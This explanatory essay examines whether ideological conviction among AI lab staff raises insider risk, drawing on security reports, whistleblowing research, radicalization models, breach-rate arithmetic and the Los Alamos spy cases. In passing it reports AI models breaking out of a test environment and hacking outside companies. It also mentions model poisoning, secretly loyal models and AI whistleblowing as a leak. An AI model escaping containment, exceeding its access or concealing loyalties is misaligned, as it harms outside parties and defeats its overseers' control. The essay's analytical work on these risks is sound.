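# Do Strong Beliefs Among AI Lab Staff Raise the Risk of Ideologically Motivated Insiders?

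## What the claim says and what counts as an ideological insider

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Like banks and defense contractors, they have to trust their staff with things that could do great harm in the wrong hands. The most important are a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's monitoring or safeguards. Staff can also tamper with a model before its release, or pass on research methods that took years to work out. An insider is a person who misuses access that an organization has granted them.

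A Lawfare article on counterintelligence lists insiders' usual motives as money, ideology, coercion and ego. The claim about AI labs concerns ideology. Many people at the labs hold strong views about what AI will do to the world, and some security writers and officials argue that these views leave the labs unusually exposed to employees who leak, steal or sabotage because they think it is right.

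### Who makes the claim

Sella Nevo, who directs a research center at the policy institute RAND, gave the clearest version in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Nevo said that real recruiters are cleverer than employers imagine and build a story around what the target already believes. Employers picture a stranger in a dark alley who offers millions for a betrayal, and they trust their committed staff to refuse. A real recruiter tells an employee who wants AI to be free for everyone that the recruiter's organization wants the same. Someone who finds the company too secretive meets a sympathetic journalist, and someone who thinks progress is too fast hears that a leak would weaken the companies' financial incentive.

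Nevo also gave a numerical example in which a chief executive is 98% sure that each of the 50 employees who can read the weights won't leak them. If the 50 risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a nearly two-in-three chance of a leak. The 2% illustrates how little an employer can know about anyone and is not an observed rate of theft. It also covers bribery and extortion as well as ideology, so the result would be the same for a lab whose staff had no opinions about AI.

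An earlier argument, from an online forum on AI safety, does not depend on anyone recruiting the insider. Staff disagree about whether labs should release their models for anyone to run, so a large lab will always employ some people who think its policy is wrong. According to the argument, this raises the base rate of insider threats, which is how often they occur across a workforce. The premise is plausible, but every large employer has staff who disagree with its policies, and the conclusion holds only if such disagreement leads some of them to betray their employer.

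*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, gives ideology a different role. Its researchers interviewed lab staff and intelligence veterans and concluded that most labs have a "deep cultural aversion" to serious security measures, which "transhumanist or other ideologies" sometimes reinforce. (Transhumanists hope that technology will carry humanity past its biological limits.) The concern here is that belief makes a lab careless about spies, rather than that it leads staff to become spies. Gladstone's main worry about personnel is the Chinese state, which can pressure researchers through relatives in China. Gladstone also sees conviction as an asset in one respect. Because many researchers regard their work as a calling, it expects many of the best to tolerate the isolation and surveillance of a highly secure project.

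Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has voiced the same fear. In March 2026 he warned on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military or ignored instructions, as Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. Michael was discussing Anthropic, which had refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Ma mentions no case of a developer doing this. Michael also made a similar charge against the company as a whole, objecting to a "policy preference" in its model, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*.

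Two research papers from mid-2026 list ideology as a motive for insiders. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. They warn that a single insider could steal years of research in minutes, whether motivated by financial pressure, foreign recruitment or ideology. Their examples are North Korean operatives who took American IT jobs under stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They give no example of an ideological insider. The vetting they recommend would not obviously find one either, since it covers finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, substance use, employment history and social media. The experts they consulted ranked such vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

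Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, assess who might secretly alter a model's behavior. They rate insiders "moderately likely" to try, the same as terrorist groups and lower than states. The motives they give for insiders are ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance. The rating is a judgment that weighs the deterrent of prosecution against the advantages of legitimate access, and it is not based on a count of past insiders. They single out executives for scrutiny because a chief executive could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for that danger, but these corporate scandals had little to do with ideology.

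Both papers assert that ideology can motivate insiders, but neither offers evidence of how often it does. The motive may still be real, but other recent work on the same threats focuses on other things. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues asked experts how research secrets might escape from a lab. The experts thought that attackers at every level of skill could exploit weaknesses in personnel and process, and the study stresses employees who give secrets away by accident, in casual conversation or a conference talk. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden triggers in AI models, gives two alleged thefts and an intern's alleged sabotage as its examples of insider threats. The only purpose it gives is a commercial one, a Google employee's alleged plan to start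 an AI company in China.

### Which acts count

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defense institute RUSI, defines an insider as someone who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, or intending to, for unauthorized purposes. US government definitions also include people who do harm unwittingly. Carelessness can cause serious damage, but it has no bearing on whether belief drives people to break trust.

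An ideological insider is an insider whose main motive is a belief about what is right, rather than money, grievance, coercion or career. The belief need only be the main motive, because motives mix. A resentful employee may describe a grudge as a principle, and Nevo's recruiters offer personal benefits along with the flattering story. Nevo's scenario also shows that the categories listed in *AI Security Priorities* can overlap. An engineer who hands weights to a foreign agent, believing they will go to a charity for open AI, is both an ideological insider and a foreign recruit.

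Such a person might do anything from signing a letter to wrecking a training run. The acts below run roughly from the most open and least damaging to the most covert and harmful, though a leaked document can do more damage than a small unauthorized change to a model.

| Act | What the employee does | Insider act? |
|---|---|---|
| Open dissent | Objects inside the company or signs a public letter | No |
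| Resignation | Leaves, with or without a public explanation | No |
| Protected whistleblowing | Reports suspected wrongdoing to a recipient, and in a way, that the law protects | No, though employers may dispute it |
| Sharing with an outside body | Gives confidential material to a research group, campaign or agency without permission or legal protection | Usually, but disputed |
| Leaking to the press | Gives confidential material to a journalist | Usually, but disputed |
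| Altering a system | Changes a model, its training data or its safeguards without authority | Yes |
| Stealing weights | Copies a model's weights out of the company | Yes |
| Sabotage | Deliberately damages models, research or equipment | Yes |

AI staff have publicly objected and resigned, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit, without misusing their access. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). That March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and posted the reasons online, as Ma reported.

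People dispute the middle of the ladder because they disagree about what makes a disclosure "unauthorized". An employer may think that only the employer can authorize a disclosure, while an employee may think that the law or the public interest can. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. If authorization depends only on such an agreement, an employee who takes a safety concern to almost anyone outside the company counts as an insider threat. Critics of the agreements would say that the contract is at fault.

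The same difficulty arises with AI models. In *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*, Apollo Research treats whistleblowing by an AI model as a potential leak if it involves classified or sensitive information, regardless of any good the disclosure might do. Disclosing the same document can fall on three different rungs, depending on whether it goes to a regulator, a nonprofit or a reporter. Counting leaks and thefts together makes a workforce of objectors look like thieves, but leaving leaks out would miss some real breaches of trust, so the two need separate counts.

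### Four groups of believers

Four sets of beliefs come up most often in this argument. They overlap, and one person can hold more than one of them.

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is the top priority. Someone who judges acts by their results and believes a catastrophe is at stake could justify almost any breach, from leaking proof of a hidden danger to destroying a model. But the same fear has made adherents eager to protect model weights. VentureBeat reported in December 2023 that Nevo and the other researchers on RAND's study of weight theft had strong ties to the movement, and that Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, ran a reading group on information security for people who share the movement's aims. Nevo replied that effective altruists had until recently been among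 the main groups working on AI security, so anyone who had been in the field for long had probably dealt with them. Some of the people who warn about ideological insiders therefore come from one of the groups under suspicion.

Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible and that restraint does harm. In January 2024, VentureBeat described effective accelerationism, the best-known form of the view, as the polar opposite of effective altruism. An accelerationist might feel justified in switching off a safeguard, or in passing a result the lab had shelved to a rival that would use it. But a scandal can delay a lab by months, which would work against the accelerationist's aim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a leading proponent of acceleration. In July 2026, OpenAI's models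 broke out of a test environment and hacked outside companies, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. No human insider was involved, but an employee's breach could cause a similar delay.

Open-source advocates want powerful models released for anyone to run and modify, and an insider who shares that goal could achieve it by leaking the weights. In a similar case, Meta gave thousands of researchers access to its LLaMA 1 model, and someone put the weights online within a couple of weeks, as Jeffrey Ladish recalled in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024). However, the people with access were outside researchers, and Ladish gave no motive for the leak. Mainstream advocates also stop short of asking for every model to be open. More than 50 companies signed a July 2026 letter in favor of open weights that did not propose this, according to the Center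 for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Open-source software also depends on licenses that developers choose to grant, and someone who steals a model cannot grant one.

Safety pessimists think that advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe on its present course. Gladstone's researchers found that specialists in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI at 10% to 80%. To someone who believes the higher estimates, sabotage can look like self-defense. But stealing weights puts a dangerous model into more hands, and crippling a cautious lab may give the lead to a reckless one. Competition between labs is also why many worried employees want a slowdown to be collective. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports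 on a public statement that asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The software developer Simon Willison soon afterwards gave the number of signatures as 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so worried employees and some of their bosses openly agreed on this point.

### Three questions that the claim runs together

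In its narrowest reading, the claim is that strong beliefs make ideological breaches more likely. A single dramatic case can't settle this. Testing it requires comparing the number of ideological breaches per staff-year (one person's work for one year) at AI labs with the rate at workplaces where fewer people hold strong beliefs.

Strong beliefs could make ideological breaches more common without raising insider risk as a whole, because the same belief that tempts one employee to leak may lead others to refuse bribes or report a suspicious colleague. In an invented example, an ordinary software company has one ideological breach and nine other breaches per 100,000 staff-years, while a company full of believers has three ideological breaches and five others. The believers' company has three times as many ideological breaches but fewer breaches in total, eight rather than ten. It could still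 be at greater risk if its three ideological breaches did far more damage than the breaches it avoided.

The meaning of "unusually" depends on which employers AI labs are compared with. Weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and newspapers also attract people who care about what their work means for the world, and some of those people have disclosed their employers' secrets for reasons of conscience. AI labs might have more ideological breaches than an ordinary software company but no more than a newsroom. In that case, the risk would come from mission-driven work in general, and the particular beliefs of AI staff would explain little of it.

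## How strong conviction can lead to a breach of trust, or prevent one

People who join a company to serve a cause have a reason to protect the company while it serves that cause, and may have a reason to work against it if it stops. Researchers have studied both possibilities in hospitals, schools and government departments, and in online experiments. None of this research covers AI labs, and most of it concerns whistleblowing or effort at work rather than theft. It can still show how conviction might lead an employee to protect a company or work against it, and roughly how strong the effect might be.

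### When the employer abandons the cause

Organizational psychologists call the things employees expect of an employer beyond the written contract a psychological contract. For a long time they studied only two kinds of expectation: fair pay and conditions, and longer-term support such as job security. In *Violations of principle* (2003), Thompson and Bunderson proposed adding a third kind, based on ideology, which forms an ideological contract. On their account, some employees believe that their employer owes them a genuine commitment to a cause as well as a salary, and that they owe the employer help in advancing it.

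An employer can break such a contract without leaving the employee any worse off. A newspaper that drops its investigations to please advertisers may pay its reporters as before, while its readers lose out. People who feel personally cheated tend to retaliate. *Serving the cause when my organization does not* (Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) cites meta-analyses that link broken promises about pay or careers to poor work, withdrawal and misconduct. But someone whose employer has betrayed a cause may care more about repairing the damage than about getting even. Thompson and Bunderson thought that such employees might try harder to "rectify the violation on moral grounds".

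Thompson and Bunderson offered a theory without data. Deng and colleagues tested part of it on 362 medical professionals and 129 of their supervisors. Staff who thought their hospital had betrayed its ideals brooded on it, which led them to reaffirm the values that mattered to them at work. They then did more on their own initiative for the people the hospital was meant to serve, and worked harder to improve their skills. The pattern was stronger among those who identified closely with their profession.

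This is only partly reassuring for AI labs. A doctor can make up for a hospital's failings by giving patients more time, without needing anyone's permission. An employee who thinks a lab is about to release a dangerous model has no obvious equivalent, because working harder would usually help the release. The employee could argue with managers, resign, tell outsiders or interfere with the model. Deng and colleagues' findings suggest that people respond to the betrayal of a cause by acting to support it. Whether that leads to a breach of trust depends on what other options they have.

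Not every disappointment at work is a betrayal of principle. In *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, Bunderson argued that doctors respond differently when an employer fails them as a professional institution than when it fails them as an administrative one. By the same reasoning, a researcher angry about a canceled safety project may behave quite differently from one angry about a bonus, even if both look equally disgruntled to a manager.

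### Fairness, loyalty and outside communities

An employee who thinks the company has done wrong may hesitate to report colleagues. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, attribute this hesitation to a conflict between fairness, which means treating everyone equally, and loyalty, which means favoring one's own group. They tested the idea in five online studies.

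In the first study, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who ranked fairness above loyalty were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. In two experiments, with 142 and 151 participants, the researchers asked some people to write about why justice matters more than loyalty and the rest to argue the reverse. Those who argued for justice were more willing to report offenses, by 0.47 and 0.36 of a standard deviation respectively. Another 135 people recalled a real decision about whether to report someone they knew. Those who had reported the person gave fairness as the stronger motive, while those who had kept quiet gave loyalty. In the last study, 157 people saw sloppy work supposedly done by another participant, and those who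 had just written about fairness were more willing to report it, by 0.37 of a standard deviation.

These effects are modest, and the participants had almost nothing to lose by reporting. Waytz and colleagues wrote in a newspaper article that a few minutes of essay writing won't turn government contractors into leakers.

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) examines decisions with more at stake, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the previous year, the researchers compared 1,764 who reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who did not report it. The survey measured concern for others through statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements", which many AI researchers would presumably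 endorse. Each extra point on that five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, the largest effect of any factor in the analysis. Since 57% of the people compared had reported, that would raise a typical employee's chance of reporting from 57% to about 64%. Each extra point of worry about disloyalty, on a four-point scale, multiplied the odds by 0.88.

The federal employees answered after the event, so some who had spoken up may have described themselves as public-spirited to fit what they had done. The loyalty effect also became marginal once the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. To address the hindsight problem, Dungan and colleagues ran a second study in which 150 American workers rated their values before learning that they would be asked about whistleblowing. On seven-point scales, willingness to report rose by 0.24 points for each additional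 point of concern for others and fell by 0.28 for each additional point of worry about disloyalty. These results agree with the first study, although the second measured only intentions.

People who care about the wider world seem somewhat more willing to report wrongdoing. But most of the federal whistleblowers told a supervisor or another official in their own agency, which security officers would not count as a breach. Among those who reported, concern for others did not significantly predict who went outside the agency.

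Loyalty doesn't always favor the employer. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people can see whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society as a whole. People can also feel loyal to a smaller outside group. An open-source developer or an effective altruist who works at a lab may have friends, former colleagues and a reputation in a movement that existed before the job and will outlast it. Telling that community about a danger may feel like an act of loyalty. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees who identified strongly with their profession reduced their productivity and compliance with company policy more sharply after their employer broke its promises. In their own hospital study, the same attachment made people work harder for the cause. A strong outside identity may therefore make someone both more useful to the cause and less obedient to the employer.

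Whether a community discourages a breach of trust or encourages one depends on what it approves of. A movement that regards leaked model weights as a catastrophe will shame a member who leaks them, while one that wants every model released may treat the same person as a hero.

### How a shared mission can protect the employer

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models employees who care about what their organization does. An employee chooses a level of effort, e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Effort reduces the employee's well-being by e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employee receives a bonus, b, and, if they believe in the mission, satisfaction worth θ. The employee does best by choosing e = b + θ, so belief can replace some of the bonus.

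The employer values success at π and keeps π − b after paying a bonus of b. If an employee who values success at θ has no attractive offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is at least π. Suppose, for illustration, that π is 0.6. An employee who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. An employee with a θ of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. A good outside offer would force the employer to pay more, but an employee who believes in the mission would still accept a smaller bonus than someone with the same offer and no interest in the mission.

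Besley and Ghatak wrote about effort and pay, so applying their model to security is an extrapolation. If believers will serve a mission for less money, they should demand a larger bribe to damage it. The bribe has to outweigh the harm the employee thinks the theft would do to the cause, and no realistic sum may be enough for someone who thinks a stolen model could kill people. This protection fails if the employee comes to believe the theft would serve the cause. The recruiters Sella Nevo imagines try to create that belief, because an employee who accepts their story may hand over the weights for free.

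The model also shows how an employer that relies on belief can suffer when the belief disappears. Suppose the lab in the example changes its mission and the believer's θ falls to zero, while the bonus stays at 0.2. The project now succeeds only 20% of the time, less often than with the employee who never cared and earned a bonus of 0.3. Besley and Ghatak call such a change "mission drift" and suggest that a board of trustees could guard against it. A disappointed employee in the model can only make less effort, so the model leaves out theft and sabotage, which worry security staff most.

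In the model, employees also do more for an employer whose mission matches their own than for one with a different mission. An argument about insider risk therefore can't rely only on how many lab staff hold strong views about AI, because it also matters whether those views match the employer's mission. A company that keeps its models closed might employ one person who joined for that reason and another who wants all the models released. Both would count as having strong views, though the first is likely to be among the company's most devoted employees and the second among those most likely to leak.

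*Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011), a study of Dutch middle managers in education, reports that managers felt they owed their employer more when it had kept its ideological promises, even after accounting for other factors. Feeling obliged to an employer isn't the same as refusing a bribe, but it would plausibly make refusal more likely.

### Voice and exit

Albert Hirschman's two alternatives to a covert breach, objecting from within and leaving, matter most to people with convictions. He argues that loyalty makes dissatisfied members slower to leave and gives them a reason to push for change first. We would therefore expect an employee who believes in a lab's mission to complain before quitting, and to quit before stealing anything, as long as complaining and quitting both seem worthwhile.

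Dungan and colleagues' survey offers some support. Of the 1,764 federal whistleblowers, 1,405 reported only within their agency. The other 359 went to outsiders, including other oversight agencies, the police, union representatives, Congress and the news media. Of those 359, 272 had also reported internally, so only 87 people, or 5%, used outside channels alone.

Employees were more likely to keep their reports inside the organization the fairer they thought it was and the better it had taught them about reporting wrongdoing. Each extra point on a five-point scale of fairness multiplied the odds by 1.17, and each extra point for teaching multiplied them by 1.12. These effects are small, and the causation may run the other way, since employees whose reports went nowhere may have decided afterward that the agency was unfair. Still, an employer can change its complaints procedure much more easily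 than its employees' morals.

Resignation reduces the risk of a breach less than it seems to. A person who resigns loses access to the company's systems but keeps what they know. If the most worried employees leave first, fewer people remain to object, and those who do may find it harder to be heard. Confidentiality agreements like those that OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained about in 2024 can weaken both resigning and objecting as alternatives to a breach, because they restrict what people can say during and after their employment.

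### Why opinion predicts action poorly

People who approve of an extreme act rarely commit it. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) reviewed research on terrorism after the September 11 attacks and concluded that researchers and officials had confused radical opinions with radical actions. They proposed separate pyramid models for opinions and actions.

People who don't care about a cause form the base of the opinion pyramid. Sympathizers are above them, followed by people who think violence for the cause is justified and, at the top, people who feel a personal duty to commit it. Inactive people form the base of the action pyramid. Activists who stay within the law are above them, followed by radicals who break it and, at the top, terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone near the top of one may be near the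 bottom of the other.

Far more people hold radical ideas than act on them. McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, of whom perhaps hundreds had taken jihadist action. From such figures they conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Many of those who do take radical action have no radical ideas and act for love, status, revenge or escape.

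Open protest doesn't seem to be a halfway stage either. In a comparison described by McCauley and Moskalenko, 28 nonviolent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protests than 58 al-Qaeda-inspired terrorists from the same countries. The groups were small, but the result fits surveys cited in an update of the model, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026), which found that willingness to engage in lawful activism and in radicalism were separate dimensions. If lab staff are similar, signing an open letter doesn't move an engineer closer to stealing weights.

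Terrorism is an imperfect guide to leaks, which take less effort and are less morally horrifying. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act. Unlike most such people, an engineer with access to a model's weights already has both. The 99% figure may therefore understate the risk from the few employees with the most access.

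A belief can also be a poor predictor of what any one person will do, even when people who hold it act at a much higher rate than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people with some extreme opinion act on it, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. An employer who fired everyone with the opinion would be wrong about 99 people out of 100, but people with the opinion would still be 20 times as likely to act. McCauley and Moskalenko's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat believers as suspects, but it doesn't show that believers and other people pose the same risk.

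McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledge one exception to their model, the "caring-compelled" attacker. This is a sane, sociable and often idealistic person whose sympathy for victims of injustice makes them feel obliged to act alone. Their example is Clayton Waagner, an opponent of abortion who twice shut down clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. Such people may be rare, but they fit the fear about AI labs better than typical terrorist recruits do, because their opinions lead fairly directly to their actions.

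### What else has to go wrong

If conviction alone rarely produces a breach, other factors must distinguish the few people who act on it. Shaw and Sellers looked for those factors in past cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). They describe a path with four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order.

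1. The person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a psychiatric or alcohol problem, difficulty getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with a hostile or competing group.
2. Stress at home, at work or over money then puts pressure on that weakness.
3. The person starts to behave in ways that worry colleagues, such as picking fights or violating security rules.
4. The organization ignores the warning signs or responds in a way that makes matters worse.

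Ideology isn't one of the predispositions. The nearest item is contact with a risky group, which Shaw and Sellers define broadly enough to include contacts with an innocent professional explanation. At a lab that recruits from movements with views on AI, this item could apply to much of the staff, which would make it nearly useless for singling anyone out.

In a 2010 study they cite, 92% of insiders had been through at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they gave controlled or classified information to a foreign government. In the same study, 80% of offenders had already come to their employer's attention for worrying behavior. But most people have a bad experience at work sooner or later, so without the same figure for employees who never spied, nobody can tell how much such an experience adds to the risk.

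Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to do harm, and that researchers have not yet shown they can predict who will. PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research center on personnel security, also calls the critical path a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model. The critical path is more useful as a list of points where an employer can still change the outcome.

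For committed staff, the employer's response matters most. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost the job for spying on executives' communications. Several years later the officer hacked the company, and blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had handled the dismissal. In another study they cite, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage against critical information systems. For someone with an ideological contract, a harsh response to an objection could both add a personal grievance and seem to confirm that the employer no longer cares about the cause.

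Colleagues often have a chance to intervene. Other people knew of the insider's plans in 31% of the attacks on financial firms that Shaw and Sellers cite, and these were most often coworkers. A culture of strong belief could make reporting more or less likely. Coworkers who think a theft would be disastrous have a strong reason to report it, but they may keep quiet if the insider is a friend. In one of Waytz and colleagues' experiments, willingness to report an offender averaged 5.42 out of 7 for a stranger and 4.31 for a friend.

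### How small rates add up

Nevo's example gave each of 50 employees a 2% risk of leaking, but much smaller risks also add up across a workforce. If each of n people has a probability p of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 200 people, that chance is 2% a year if p is 1 in 10,000 and 18% if p is 1 in 1,000. Almost every employee is trustworthy in both cases, and the employer could not tell from interviews or background checks which rate applied.

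Like Nevo's example, the formula assumes that the risks are independent. Strong conviction makes this doubtful, because a single management decision can anger all the believers at once. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 in nine years out of ten, and 1 in 100 in the year when the company abandons a promise its staff care about. The chance of at least one breach is then 2% in an ordinary year and 87% in the bad one, an average of about 10% a year. Spreading the same total risk evenly over the decade would give about 20% a year. Concentrating the risk in one year therefore leads to fewer years with a breach, but more people act in the bad year, and they may help one another.

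The formula also does not distinguish between types of breach. To separate ideological breaches from financial ones, suppose, again with invented rates, that committed staff carry out 3 ideological breaches and 1 financial breach per 10,000 staff-years, while other staff carry out 0.5 and 4. If 120 of a lab's 200 staff (60%) are committed, its expected number of ideological breaches a year is (120 × 3 + 80 × 0.5) / 10,000, or 0.040. The second row of the table shows the same calculations for a lab with 20 committed staff.

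| Lab with 200 staff | Ideological breaches expected a year | Financial breaches expected a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% committed | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.084 |
| 10% committed | 0.015 | 0.074 | 0.089 |

The more committed lab can expect an ideological breach about once in 25 years, and the other lab about once in 67. Counting both kinds of breach, each lab can expect one roughly every 11 or 12 years, with slightly fewer at the more committed lab. On these numbers, strong beliefs make ideological breaches more likely but do not raise insider risk as a whole.

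A small change in the assumed rates would reverse the second answer, which holds only while committed staff have a lower combined rate than other staff (here, 4 breaches per 10,000 staff-years against 4.5). If their ideological rate were 4 instead of 3, the lab with more committed staff would have the higher total, 0.096 against 0.091. The same would happen if committed staff took bribes as often as other staff. The assumption that they have a lower financial rate is among the least tested, because it rests largely on an inference from Besley and Ghatak's model.

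Real headcounts and cases might replace the invented rates, but events this rare give little information about any single lab. At the rates in the table, the more committed lab would have about a 67% chance of going ten years without an ideological breach, and the less committed one about 86%.

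## Soviet spies at Los Alamos, 1943–1946

Between 1943 and 1946, at least four staff members spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where the United States built the first atomic bombs as part of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos is the closest historical parallel to an AI lab. Its managers competed for a small pool of scientists. According to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, recruiting was "extremely difficult" because most candidates already had important war work and needed a compelling reason to leave it. The scientists knew what they were building, and many thought it would shape the world after the war. Some also had strong political convictions.

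Los Alamos is an imperfect parallel for AI labs. The Army controlled the site and censored the mail, and the Soviet Union, whose agents were looking for recruits, was a wartime ally that many Americans on the left admired. Not everyone had come to Los Alamos out of conviction, either. At the height of the war effort, 42% of the workforce wore an Army uniform, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor to one of the project's other plants. Two of the four spies were soldiers whom the Army had posted there for their technical skills.

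### Two committed communists

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, did the most damage. He was a senior physicist at Los Alamos and helped develop the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. In a confession of January 1950, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had first meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was under way, but he agreed to supply details when they asked. At Los Alamos he gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, an act he called "the worst I have done".

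Fuchs volunteered to spy for the Russians in 1942, while working on Britain's atomic project and before he reached Los Alamos, according to The National Archives' summary of his file at MI5, the British security service. He told his interrogators that he had believed Russia was building a new world and had wanted a part in it. He kept his communist and democratic loyalties "in two separate compartments", as Time's *East Germany* quotes him, and so did not feel that he was betraying his friends. The judge who sentenced him to 14 years assumed that he had not spied for gain, according to *The Man Who Stole the H-Bomb*, a newspaper account of the case. After the war, Fuchs began to have doubts and held some material back, but he kept passing secrets until early 1949.

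Oscar Seborer, an Army technician with training in electrical engineering, escaped public notice until Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, using FBI files and notes on Soviet intelligence records. They found that all the Seborer children were drawn to the American Communist Party. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer and family friend who had worked for the Soviet trade agency in New York, acted as go-between. A Soviet message from 1947 describes a group of agents that included three brothers, one of whom had supplied information from Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes conclude that the brothers were Oscar, Stuart and Max Seborer.

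It is unclear how much Oscar passed on. Needleman told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but according to the 1947 message, the group had hardly done any spying. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have given more to Soviet military intelligence before 1945. Carr (2020), the senior historian at the laboratory's research center, used the laboratory's classified records for *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*. He found that Seborer probably knew a lot about the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators, but thinks Seborer had only a limited view of the project and knew far less than Fuchs.

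Seborer left no account of why he spied. He fled to the Soviet bloc with his brother Stuart in the early 1950s and died in Moscow in 2015. At his funeral, a friend said that both brothers had kept their communist beliefs. Belief is therefore his most likely motive, but he shared it, and apparently the spying, with his brothers, and the surviving evidence does not show how much he acted from conviction and how much from family loyalty.

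### Theodore Hall's fear of a monopoly

Theodore Hall's stated reason had more to do with the bomb itself. He was a Harvard physicist who arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, aged 18, and ran experiments for the implosion bomb. That autumn he went to New York on leave, found a Soviet agent and handed over a report on the laboratory. He later passed on details of the bomb's design and of several ways to purify plutonium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Theodore Hall*.

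In 1997, Hall said that in 1944 he had worried about what an American monopoly of atomic weapons might lead to if a depression followed the war, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999). He feared that a fascist government might come to power in the United States and use the bomb to dominate the world, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. Like Fuchs, he said he had planned to give away very little. He had "contemplated a brief encounter with a Soviet agent" just to reveal that the project existed. Both men may have been playing down their guilt. If they were telling the truth, two of the most damaging spies of the century began with what they thought was a limited disclosure.

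Hall gave his explanation more than 50 years after the event, and The Independent cautions that the evidence for his motives is largely his own word. In November 1944, Soviet officers in New York cabled Moscow that Hall was "politically developed" and had acted on the advice of a friend, Saville Sax, but they did not mention a monopoly. American codebreakers later decrypted the cable in the Venona program, and it appears in the Wilson Center's *Venona New York KGB 1944*. The officers used the same code word for Hall and Sax, and the American translators thought it might mean a member of the Young Communist League.

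The two accounts are compatible. Fear of a monopoly gave Hall a reason to want a second country to have the bomb, and his sympathy for the Soviet Union helps explain why he trusted Stalin's government with it. He later conceded that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, though he still thought he had been right in essence. Concern about the bomb was common among people who never spied, including other scientists who worried about a monopoly. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. Hall's politics, his age and his friendship with Sax therefore probably made the difference.

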